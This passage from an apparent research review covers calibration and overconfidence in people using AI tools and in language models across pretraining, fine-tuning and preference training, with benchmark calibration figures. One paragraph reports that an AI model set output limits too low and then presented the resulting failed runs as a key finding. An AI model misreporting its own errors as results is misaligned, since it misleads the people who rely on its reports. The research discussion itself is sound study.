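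The extra pages barely helped Oskamp's judges, so his study doesn't show a successful boost harming calibration. Its result is closer to that of the 1967 amphetamine trial, in which students' ratings rose without an increase in their scores.

Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, found in three studies that confidence rose more than accuracy as people received more information. In one study, people who knew college football well predicted game results from statistics, without seeing the schools' names. Tsai and colleagues argue that people can use only so much information effectively, but don't allow for this limit when they judge how much the extra information has helped. Extra information can also hurt performance. In a betting experiment in *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), sports fans earned less money when they knew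 the teams' names, but still believed that knowing them improved their predictions.

The result may depend on how people express confidence. When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains an unknown figure, the range is usually too narrow. More information can reduce this overconfidence, because people then predict the figure more accurately and give wider ranges.

### Practice

In *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018), Sanchez and Dunning tracked people's confidence as they learned an unfamiliar skill. Participants diagnosed invented "zombie diseases" from helpful but unreliable symptoms, and learned after every case whether they had been right. They were not overconfident at the start, but after a few cases their confidence rose sharply while their accuracy improved only gradually. Sanchez and Dunning attributed this rise to mistaken theories that participants had formed from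 very little experience. Later cases exposed some of the mistakes, and confidence levelled off for a while as accuracy caught up, then began to rise again.

This is a better example of a real gain with lost calibration than anything in the research on information, though the size of the loss depends on when researchers measure it. A study that stopped after the first few cases would find a much larger loss than one that stopped during the pause. Sanchez and Dunning found a similar pattern in surveys of financial knowledge, where young adults' self-ratings rose faster than their knowledge. But those surveys compared people of different ages, who may differ for other reasons.

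Constant feedback on the participants' answers didn't prevent the surge. Feedback on confidence seems to work better. Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, trained 61 people on a visual task over eight sessions. One group received feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy, and the other only on their answers. The group with feedback on confidence improved more on the Brier score, and the improvement carried over to a memory task they had not practised. The improvement came partly from a shift in average confidence and partly from a higher M-ratio, the measure of discrimination that adjusts for skill.

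*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) gives a less certain example. Among people who had misjudged their own scores, the average error fell from 1.67 to 1.14 questions after a tutorial. Some of that fall would probably have happened without the tutorial, because people selected for a large error on one test tend to make a smaller one on the next. The tutorial had no detectable effect on how often people answered correctly when an AI misled them.

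### Three errors people make with a tool

Someone who uses a tool can misjudge their unaided ability, their result with the tool, or the tool's own ability. Suppose a student would score 10 out of 20 alone and 13 with a chatbot, and the chatbot would score 14 by itself. She makes the first error if she believes she would score 13 alone, the second if she believes she would score 17 with the chatbot, and the third if she believes the chatbot would score 18 by itself.

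If a chatbot user misjudges how well she does alone or with the chatbot, that counts as lost calibration if her error is larger than it was before she had the tool. Both are judgments about answers she gives, even if the chatbot supplied some of them. Overrating the chatbot doesn't count by itself because that mistake is about the tool rather than her answers, like the mistaken belief that an Adderall capsule has helped. But it can cause her to overestimate how well she does with the chatbot if she hands in its answers.

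### Internet search

Research on search engines has mostly examined how people judge their unaided ability. *Searching for Explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015) reports nine experiments in which some people looked up explanations online and then rated how well they could answer questions on unrelated topics. They rated themselves higher than people who had not searched, even when the experiments controlled for time spent and material read. Fisher and colleagues concluded that people mistake access to information for understanding. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) replicated the effect in four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching.

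The effect may not apply to everyone. *Modeling Changes in Individuals' Cognitive Self-Esteem* (2025) found that access to a search engine raised self-ratings among people who initially rated their knowledge low, but not among those who rated it high. However, people who give unusually low ratings the first time tend to give higher ones later, with or without a search engine.

These experiments asked people to rate how well they could explain things but didn't test their explanations. Looking up one topic shouldn't improve anyone's knowledge of an unrelated one, so the higher ratings probably reflect a rise in confidence with no gain in accuracy. Without marked answers, we can't tell how overconfident the searchers were.

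### AI help on law-school problems

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of AI assistance and self-assessment. In its first experiment, 246 people answered 20 logical reasoning problems from the American Law School Admission Test using ChatGPT (GPT-4o), which they had to message at least once per problem. After each answer they rated their confidence on a slider from "unsure" to "certain", and at the end they estimated how many problems they had got right.

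They got 13.0 right on average, compared with 9.5 in an earlier sample of 3,543 people who had solved the same problems without AI. But they thought they had got 16.5 right. They also made the other two errors:

| What participants estimated | Average estimate | Actual average | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their score with ChatGPT | 16.5 | 13.0 | 3.5 |
| ChatGPT's score by itself | 17.7 | 13.7 | 4.1 |
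| Their own score without ChatGPT | 11.6 | 9.5 (the earlier sample) | about 2 |

Trust in ChatGPT could account for much of the overestimate of the joint result. By their own descriptions, 59% of participants relied heavily on its answers, often pasting in the question and accepting the reply. Someone who does that and thinks ChatGPT gets nearly 18 out of 20 will expect a score close to 18. People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more.

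*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) concludes from this work that AI widens the gap between people's self-assessments and their performance. But a large overestimate with AI doesn't show that AI caused it, because people might overestimate just as much without AI. The first experiment's only comparison group was a sample that other researchers had collected. The second had its own group without AI, and people in both groups were promised extra money for accurate estimates.

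| Second experiment | Without AI (207 people) | With AI (245 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems right, out of 20 | 9.7 | 13.3 |
| Estimated number right | 13.6 | 17.1 |
| Overestimate | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Average confidence on the 100-step slider | about 75 | about 85 |
| Type-2 AUROC | 0.61 | 0.62 |

AI raised the scores and the estimates by almost the same amount. We can calculate from the published test statistics that the 95% interval for the difference in overestimation is about −0.9 to 0.7 problems, or −4 to 3 percentage points. That lies within the five-point margin used for the drug trials, so by that standard AI did not damage people's calibration. People overestimated themselves badly whether or not they used AI, so the title of Aalto University's public statement about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, is misleading.

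Given the hard-easy effect, a gain of 18 percentage points in accuracy would normally reduce overconfidence by 10 to 13 points, so the overestimate should arguably have shrunk. The estimates of total scores show no such fall, but the slider ratings do. If we treat the slider as a percentage scale, confidence exceeded accuracy by about 27 points without AI and 18 points with it. These figures are rough because the slider had no percentages on it, but the gap did not appear to grow on either measure.

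Discrimination is harder to judge. The two groups' AUROC scores are nearly equal, but the AI group was more accurate, so there could still be a small loss of discrimination. Discrimination was poor in both groups. People using AI had an average confidence of 86 in their right answers and 83 in their wrong ones.

The comparison also has a design weakness. Fernandes and colleagues recruited 250 people for each group but don't report assigning them at random. They excluded 43 people from the group without AI and 5 from the group with it, mostly for finishing too quickly. The excluded people may have judged themselves differently from those who remained.

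### Other trials of AI assistance

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) randomly assigned 300 participants to plan events, such as a camping trip, with or without advice from a chatbot. The advice made people's plans more accurate and increased their confidence in themselves and in the AI. The relationship between self-confidence and accuracy did not change, which agrees with Fernandes and colleagues' second experiment. However, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7, so the trial couldn't show whether they were too confident. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people could choose whether to ask for advice. Those who relied on it wrote more detailed plans but often missed an important step that the researchers had removed from the chatbot's answer.

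An experiment at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research seems to point the other way, but the researchers chose questions that the AI was likely to get wrong. According to Tom's Guide's *I put ChatGPT to the test*, people who consulted the AI became much more confident even when it misled them. This shows that people can trust bad advice, but it provides little evidence about what happens when AI improves performance.

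Experience with an assistant doesn't necessarily correct people's opinion of it. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks. Participants who had first been assigned to work with AI chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had first worked alone. They were more likely to choose it even for easy tasks, where it saved no time or effort on average. Koch describes a 301-person experiment in which longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both results concern people's opinions of the tool, so they don't count as lost calibration, but they help explain how people can come to overrate work they have done with it.

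### After the assistant is gone

In a school experiment that Koch summarizes, nearly a thousand students practised mathematics over a term, some with a GPT-4 tutor. Students who used an ordinary version of the tutor did 48% better than the control group during practice but 17% worse in a later test without it. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) add in *Designing Against Deskilling* that these students did not recognize the decline. They had apparently become worse at judging their unaided performance, though by then they had also lost their performance boost.

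Maier and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 704 adults, who practised fractions and then took a six-question test without help. During practice, people with an AI assistant got 77% right and those without it got 68%. On the test, the AI group scored 62% and the other group 65%, not a significant difference. Both groups underestimated their scores when asked to predict them before the test, by 0.5 questions after practice with AI and 0.9 after practice without it. Type-2 AUROC was 0.70 with AI and 0.75 without. The groups did not differ significantly in underestimation or AUROC, but six answers per person are very few for measuring discrimination.

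The design of the assistant may explain why Maier and colleagues didn't find the harm seen in the school experiment. Their assistant gave a complete answer only when asked for one, and about 60% of participants given only the assistant never asked. The researchers also told participants in advance that they would take the test unaided.

An assistant's confidence can also affect its users after they stop using it. Koch describes a randomized experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements moved towards the confidence that an AI expressed, and the shift persisted after they stopped using the AI. Most participants were overconfident to begin with, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) notes that the shift made their calibration worse.

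The same paper reports an experiment in which an AI's influence helped. Three hundred novices looked at images of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each cell was of a kind that can indicate cancer. They first judged 100 cells, learning the right answer each time, then practised with predictions from an AI that was 94% accurate, and finally judged 120 cells alone. During practice, one group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were well calibrated and mostly close to 0% or 100%. A third saw only the AI's verdicts.

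Accuracy rose from about 70% by three or four percentage points in all three groups, and calibration did not get noticeably worse in any. It improved only among people who had seen the cautious probabilities, whose expected calibration error fell by 0.046. They had learned to give fewer extreme answers, and their discrimination improved no more than the other groups'. Near-certainty is justified for a system that is right 94% of the time but not for a novice who is right about 70% of the time.

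## Larger models, longer pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Making a language model larger and training it on more text are the oldest ways to improve it. Neither seems to damage calibration, and both have sometimes improved it. The way developers train base models gives a reason to expect this.

### Why predicting text rewards honest probabilities

During pretraining, a model incurs a penalty that depends on the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty, called log loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability. A token that the model had at 50% costs 0.69, and one it had at 1% costs 4.6. Suppose a certain token follows a certain kind of passage with probability $p$, and the model gives it probability $q$. If we treat all the other tokens as a single alternative, the average loss is

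$$L(q)=-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

This is lowest when $q=p$. Log loss is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the squared deduction in the section on scoring, and a model can't lower its average loss by exaggerating.

Pretraining rewards matching the text, though, and the text may be wrong. If 30% of the passages about a popular myth repeat it as fact, the ideal predictor gives the myth a probability of 30%, however clear the evidence against it. A falling loss also doesn't prove that calibration is improving. Log loss, like the Brier score, rewards resolution as well as reliability, so a larger model can lower it just by knowing more.

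Log loss also applies to tokens, whereas users care about whole answers. Models with well-calibrated next-token probabilities are often well calibrated on whole answers too, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why. The connection isn't obvious, because a model can word the same answer in different ways, such as "Paris" or "It's Paris". The paper measures confidence by agreement among 50 sampled answers, grouped by meaning.

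Suppose, on questions where agreement is 70%, the most common answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss on those questions from 0.696 to 0.673 by shifting some probability away from all wordings of that answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume that long pretraining makes any such improvement that is easy to learn.

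An adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict how its answers will be distributed before it writes the first token. To make "Paris" answers less likely overall, the model has to change the probabilities of "Paris", "It's" and "The" at the start, and the right change depends on how confident it was going to be. Nakkiran and colleagues proved only weaker claims for these later steps in the argument, so they also tested the argument's predictions.

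They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), using trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Size made no clear difference, and models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as the largest.

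The same base models became poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step before answering. This fits the theory, because a model that needs to work out an answer can't predict it from the question alone. On school mathematics the models were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the 50 samples.

Step-by-step reasoning, itself a capability boost, appears to damage calibration here because the result compares the share of single attempts that agree on an answer with the accuracy of a vote among 50 attempts. If 60% of attempts agree on the right answer, any one attempt has exactly a 60% chance of being right, so the figure is accurate for a user who sees only one attempt.

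### What happened as models grew

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found that newer image classifiers were more accurate than their predecessors but worse calibrated. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues found that this pattern did not hold for later architectures, some of which were both accurate and well calibrated.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference between classifiers and language models to when developers stop training. Language-model developers watch the loss on text the model hasn't seen and stop before it rises. Developers of image classifiers care about the share of images the model gets wrong, and often keep training while the loss on unseen images rises.

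Suppose a classifier choosing between two labels is right on 95% of new images and gives 95% confidence every time. Its average loss is 0.20. More training raises its confidence to 99.9% without changing any of its choices. The error rate is still 5%, so someone tracking only that rate would miss the change. But the average loss has risen to 0.35, because the loss on each mistake has gone from 3.0 to 6.9.

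Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger language models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions and better at judging whether their own proposed answers were true.

A year later, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, ran a more controlled test with Pythia, a family of eight models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight learned from the same data in the same order, so size was the main difference between them. Zhu and colleagues measured token probability on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in Wikipedia passages, and answering multiple-choice exam questions.

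On ordinary text, models of every size were well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.1. On the Wikipedia names, larger models were both more accurate and better calibrated. On the exam questions, all eight models scored only slightly above chance, yet ECE fell steadily as size increased. The larger models were less confident, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that they were more aware of their limits.

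That reading may be too generous. On four-option questions, a model that guesses at random can be perfectly calibrated by giving every answer 25%. Like Anna's in the exam example, its confidence scores would not help anyone find its mistakes. The larger models had usefully learned not to give their guesses high confidence, but ECE doesn't measure whether they had learned which guesses were more likely to be right.

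Longer training had similar effects. Zhu and colleagues tested the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia at its saved checkpoints. On ordinary text, its ECE fell early and stayed low while its accuracy kept rising. On the exam questions, its accuracy barely moved, and its ECE fell until the last checkpoint, where it rose. They suggest the rise could be a sign of overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training data, but one checkpoint of one model is too little evidence to tell.

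The two papers disagree about whether size improves calibration, probably because they measured different things. Nakkiran and colleagues used agreement among sampled answers to open questions, with five worked examples in the prompt, and found that even tiny models were well calibrated, which left little room for larger ones to improve. Multiple-choice questions also require matching an answer to a letter, which small models may do badly. Neither paper found that increasing a base model's size usually harms its calibration.

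### When supervised fine-tuning helps or harms

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same log loss as pretraining, but on a much smaller set of example answers. The argument for calibration should therefore still hold for questions like those in the examples, as long as the model isn't just memorizing the answers.

Training a model repeatedly on a small data set risks memorization. On the first pass, a confident wrong guess raises the loss sharply, so training favors probabilities that reflect the model's uncertainty. By the third pass, the model may have memorized many of the answers. It can then lower its loss by giving them probabilities close to 100%, and the training set has no unseen questions on which overconfidence would raise the loss.

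Zhu and colleagues saw signs of this when they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to follow instructions. They used equal-sized samples from two data sets. Alpaca consists of instructions and answers that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written seed tasks, and OpenAssistant consists of conversations written by volunteers. They trained each model for three passes through its data. Calibration got worse with more training in almost every setting, and it worsened most with Alpaca.

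After one pass of fine-tuning on OpenAssistant, the model was better calibrated on the exam questions than the original LLaMA, perhaps because it had learned to follow the format. Later passes reversed the gain, so the effect of fine-tuning on calibration can depend on how long it continues.

Zhu and colleagues blame Alpaca's greater damage to calibration on its lack of variety. In a map of the answers by meaning, Alpaca's formed tight clusters, while OpenAssistant's were spread more evenly. But the two data sets also differ in authorship, topics and phrasing, so the comparison can't show that synthetic data is inherently harmful. A varied synthetic data set might do no more damage than a human-written one.

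The damage was much smaller with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. ECE often rose by only about 0.001 from one pass to the next. Zhu and colleagues then gave the Alpaca-trained model preference training with human-style feedback (RLHF), which did not make its calibration noticeably worse. They used LoRA for this stage too, which may partly explain this result.

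Fine-tuning presumably made the models better at following instructions, but their accuracy on the three tasks stayed roughly level throughout, while their calibration on those tasks worsened.

In another family of models, supervised fine-tuning did little harm to calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base version of Mistral 7B with a supervised fine-tuned version and a version that had also been through preference training. The first two were fairly well calibrated, and the third was significantly worse. Together with Zhu and colleagues' results, this suggests that the harm from supervised fine-tuning depends on the data and the number of passes over it, and that imitating examples isn't enough to cause it.

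Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't already know can also make its wording overconfident. Suppose the examples include "Who designed this bridge?" with a firm, correct answer that the base model doesn't know. Fine-tuning can teach the model that one name, but it can also teach it to reply with a name whenever someone asks about a bridge. Asked about a new bridge, a model whose token probabilities were still well calibrated might give five architects 20% each. It would state whichever name it sampled as firmly as the examples did, so its wording would be badly overconfident even though its token probabilities were not.

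Repeated passes could also distort the token probabilities, because the model can fit an unknown fact only by memorizing it. Familiar facts are a risk too, because if the model already assigns 90% probability to a right answer, more training on it can add confidence but hardly any knowledge. Zhu and colleagues didn't sort their examples by what LLaMA already knew, so their experiment can't show which of these effects is larger. One remedy would be to identify facts each model doesn't know and include training examples that answer questions about them with "I don't know".

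### Are newer models better calibrated?

Makers of leading models rarely publish calibration figures, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found, but one prominent benchmark does. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, each model gives an answer and states its confidence, and another model marks the answer. The published calibration error is the root mean square (RMS) of the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

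$$\text{RMS error}=\sqrt{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(a_k-\bar c_k)^2}$$

The symbols are the same as in the ECE formula. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so this error is never smaller than ECE on the same groups, and the two measures aren't interchangeable.

The RMS error also limits average confidence, because average overconfidence can't exceed it. For example, a model with 40% accuracy and an error of 50 points has an average confidence of at most 90%. The table applies this limit to results published by Scale AI. The results for 1 May 2026 are from the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, and those for 18 February are from an earlier copy of that article.

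| Developer and model | Date of figures | Accuracy (%) | RMS calibration error | Highest possible average confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-5 Pro | February | 31.6 | 49 | 81 |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.4 Pro | May | 44.3 | 38 | 82 |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 34.4 | 46 | 80 |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7 | May | 36.2 | 47 | 83 |
| Meta: Llama 4 Maverick | February | 5.7 | 83 | 89 |
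| Meta: Muse Spark | May | 40.6 | 50 | 91 |
| Google: Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | May | 46.4 | 51 | 97 |
| Moonshot: Kimi K2.5 | May | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
| Amazon: Nova Pro | May | 4.4 | 80 | 84 |

Stronger models generally have lower calibration error. Accuracy rose by 13 points and calibration error fell by 11 between the two OpenAI releases, while accuracy rose by 35 points and calibration error fell by 33 between the two Meta releases. Calibration error rose by one point for Anthropic's models, but Gemini's also changed by one point between the two dates even though the model name stayed the same, so a one-point change is too small to be meaningful.

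Most of the improvement could come from higher accuracy alone. Within each developer's pair of models, accuracy changes a great deal but the limit in the last column hardly changes. True average confidence could be somewhat lower than this limit, because it equals the limit only if a model is overconfident by the same amount in every group. If the gaps between confidence and accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 points across groups, average confidence for OpenAI's two models would be only two or three points below the limit. On that assumption, GPT-5.4 Pro was about as confident as GPT-5 Pro but right more often, like the student who kept writing 70% while a study aid improved the answers.

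Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy in May and a calibration error of 51. If it had claimed 100% confidence on every question, its error would have been 54, the worst possible for a model with that accuracy and a fixed level of confidence. Its actual error is close to that, which fits Dai and Wang's finding that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 on most questions.

Models of similar strength can also differ widely in calibration. In August 2025, Scale AI listed three models with accuracies between 19% and 22%, whose calibration errors were 72, 34 and 39. The model with an error of 34 had an average confidence of no more than 54%. None of the much stronger models in the May 2026 results had an error that low. Low calibration error is therefore possible at low accuracy, and a model's skill level doesn't make high confidence on hard questions inevitable.

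How the organizers chose the questions exaggerates the improvement over time. They accepted a question for review only if several leading models failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions at 70% confidence and gets 300 wrong. If the organizers keep only those 300, the model will look 70 points overconfident on them. Newer models were not used in the selection, so it inflates their calibration error less, though not necessarily much less if they tend to make the same mistakes. The selection therefore caused part of the very high calibration error at the benchmark's launch, when every model had an accuracy below 10%.

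Wrong answer keys have the opposite effect. FutureHouse, a research organization, suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the benchmark's own team partly confirmed this. When the key is wrong, a model that gives the true answer with 95% confidence is scored as badly overconfident. This matters more as models improve, because a larger share of their apparent errors are errors in the key.

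A revised version of Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* was announced in September 2026. It corrects questions and replaces some easy ones with harder ones. Results from the new version can't simply be added to the earlier series, because harder questions tend to increase overconfidence even when the model hasn't changed.

Even a perfect benchmark couldn't show which part of development caused a difference between two releases. GPT-5.4 Pro may differ from GPT-5 Pro in its size, pretraining text, fine-tuning examples, reinforcement learning and reasoning time. If larger size improved calibration and later training damaged it, the published calibration error would show only the net result. Comparisons within one model family, like the Pythia experiment, can separate these causes, but they use models far weaker than the ones people use now.

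### Why preferring one's own work is a different problem

Models that grade answers can also be biased towards their own. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues found that, among 20 models, the more advanced ones were no less biased, and sometimes more so.

But preferring one piece of work to another doesn't show how confident a model is in either. A model might rank its own report above an employee's while giving it only a 30% chance of being good enough. If 30% of such reports were good enough, the model would be well calibrated about its own work and wrong about the employee's. The model could also prefer its own report because the style is familiar.

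Tests on real work can come closer to showing whether models notice their own mistakes. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that staff at the research organization Epoch AI do themselves. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, but this doesn't show whether the models knew their work fell short. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a more revealing mistake from an earlier round, in October. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. This is a serious failure to recognize an error, but a single case with no stated confidence can't be scored for calibration.

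Epoch could use its tests to measure calibration by asking each model, before grading, for the probability that its work would meet each requirement. The two best models in the October round met 65% of the requirements on average. If either had given each requirement a 65% chance, it would have shown almost no overconfidence, even if it preferred its own charts to a designer's better ones.

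## Preference training

Two graphs in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) are the best-known evidence that further training can damage a language model's calibration. OpenAI tested GPT-4 before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. It compared the token probability of every option, A to D, with how often options given that probability were right. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 for the base model to 0.074 after post-training.

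These scores average over all four options, so they understate how much calibration worsened on the answers GPT-4 chose. Suppose a model gives its top option a 90% probability but is right 80% of the time. That probability is ten points too high, and the other three are together ten points too low, so the average gap across the four options is only five points. If GPT-4 was overconfident in its top options throughout, its overconfidence in the answers it chose rose from about one point to about 15.

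OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, training data or training method, or which MMLU questions it used. It did say that it trained the model on human feedback, with extra rewards for refusing harmful requests, but nobody outside the company can tell which part of this training made its calibration worse.

Post-training may also have failed to improve GPT-4's accuracy on questions of this kind. OpenAI reports that the base and post-trained models did equally well, on average, on the multiple-choice questions in a range of professional and academic exams. The post-trained model did much better on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but OpenAI published no calibration scores for that test. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite OpenAI's report as evidence that human feedback hurts calibration even as accuracy improves, but it therefore supports that claim only weakly.

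GPT-4 is now several generations old, and researchers have since repeated the comparison on open models, whose developers release versions from before and after post-training. Token probabilities usually become overconfident after post-training. The results for stated confidence are more mixed, and preference training isn't always the cause when calibration gets worse.

### Why probabilities become sharper

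Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer in each pair labeled. Developers usually train a reward model to give the better answer a higher score, then adjust the language model to produce answers that score well. They often use proximal policy optimization (PPO) for the second step. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

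Developers also penalize the model for moving away from its starting point, because a model that chases the score alone may drift into nonsense that happens to score well. If $p_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the starting model's probability for answer $y$, $r(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, training looks for the probabilities $p(y)$ that maximize

$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

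He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models Under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, use the standard solution:

$$p^*(y)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check the solution, substitute $p_{\text{ref}}(y)=Z\,p^*(y)\,e^{-r(y)/\beta}$ into the objective. The rewards cancel, leaving

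$$\beta\ln Z-\beta\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{p^*(y)}$$

The remaining sum is never negative, and it is zero only when $p$ equals $p^*$, so $p^*$ gives the highest possible value.

Now suppose a question has two plausible answers, which the starting model has at 70% and 30%. The reward for the favourite is higher by 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The odds on the favourite become

$$\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times e^{1/0.5}=2.33\times7.39=17.2$$

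The favourite's probability is therefore $17.2/18.2$, or 94.5%. If the model's favourites on such questions are right 70% of the time, the model was perfectly calibrated before and is now overconfident by 24.5 points. Its accuracy hasn't changed, because its favourites are the same.

Training makes answers sampled at random from the model, as chatbots usually do, somewhat more accurate. The starting model gives its more probable answer 70% of the time and the alternative 30% of the time, so its sampled answers are right $0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=58\%$ of the time. After training, it gives the more probable answer nearly every time, and 68% of its sampled answers are right. This gain comes from hiding the model's uncertainty, and always taking the starting model's most probable answer would have achieved it without training.

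The example assumes that the reward model scores the favourite higher than the alternatives whether or not it is right. This can happen because developers usually build the reward model from the same fine-tuned model, so the two may share errors. If the reward model instead always scored the right answer higher, the same calculation would give the favourite a probability of 94.5% when it was right and 24% when it was wrong. The trained model would then be underconfident, because it would choose correctly every time with an average confidence of 89%.

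Between these extremes, training can leave calibration intact. The formula for $p^*$ has the same form as Bayes' rule for updating a probability on new evidence, with $e^{r/\beta}$ as the strength of the evidence. A factor of 7.39 is the right strength for a reward model that picks the correct answer 88.1% of the time, independently of the starting model, because $0.881/0.119$ is about 7.4. With such a reward model, the favourites that rise to 94.5% would be correct 94.5% of the time. Sharper probabilities harm calibration only when they go beyond what the reward model's accuracy justifies. But developers don't normally choose $\beta$ to match that accuracy.

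### Preference collapse

A small $\beta$ can turn a slight preference into near-certainty. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the starting model gives each answer 50%. Reward models normally learn a score difference equal to the log odds of preference, here $\ln(0.6/0.4)=0.41$. With $\beta=1$, the trained model gives A 60%, matching the share of people who prefer it. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds on A become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives A 98%.

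Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026), Xiao and colleagues say it causes miscalibration because a model that concentrates its probability on the preferred answer ignores alternatives that may be correct. The section on restoring calibration describes their remedy.

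Consistent labels also push toward sharpening. He et al. point out that if one answer wins every comparison, the reward model can always reduce its training loss by widening the gap between the two answers' scores. The ideal gap is therefore infinite, and so is the resulting sharpening. Actual training stops well before that, so the formula gives the direction of the effect but not its size in a particular model.

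The argument also doesn't apply to the confidence a model expresses in words. A model with 94.5% of its probability on one answer could still write "I'm about 70% sure", unless training discourages it from doing so.

### Do reward models favour stated confidence?

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) first compared two pairs of public models. In each pair, one model had only supervised fine-tuning and the other also had preference training, using PPO in one pair and DPO in the other. Each model answered commonsense questions and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The models with only supervised fine-tuning used a fairly wide range of ratings, while the preference-trained models gave mostly high ones.

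Leng and colleagues then tested the reward models. They took almost 3,000 pairs of answers from a standard benchmark, each with a better and a worse answer, and added a line to each answer stating a random confidence score, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low. In some comparisons the two answers were identical except for that line, and in others the better answer had low confidence and the worse one high. They also included a DPO model, since it can score answers too. The percentages below come from their published counts.

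| Reward model | Prefers the better answer, no confidence shown | Prefers high confidence, better answer shown twice | Prefers high confidence, worse answer shown twice | Prefers the worse answer when it has the higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 92% | 97% | 87% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B reward model | 83% | 97% | 94% | 52% |
| Tülu 2 7B, trained with DPO | 75% | 60% | 59% | 36% |

A good judge should favour high confidence on the better answer and low confidence on the worse one. All three models favoured high confidence on both. A single line of text raised ArmoRM's preference for the worse answer from 8% to 59%. The DPO model had a much weaker bias.

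The test is somewhat artificial. Many of the prompts have no right answer (one asks how to detail a car), so "worse" often means less helpful rather than false. An answer that ends with a self-rating of 2 out of 10 is also odd, and people might mark it down too. Still, training with a reward model that has this bias will teach a language model to claim high confidence if the reward model scores that claim.

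### What happened when the models trained on those rewards

Leng and colleagues next trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with PPO. They tested each model on six sets of questions, covering mathematics, science, commonsense, misconceptions, counting and professional knowledge, once with direct answers and once with step-by-step reasoning. Each training method therefore has 12 results per model, and the table shows their averages.

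| Training | Llama accuracy | Llama ECE | Llama AUROC | Mistral accuracy | Mistral ECE | Mistral AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 54.9% | 0.387 | 0.560 | 58.5% | 0.369 | 0.560 |
| Ordinary PPO | 59.2% | 0.355 | 0.562 | 59.5% | 0.369 | 0.548 |
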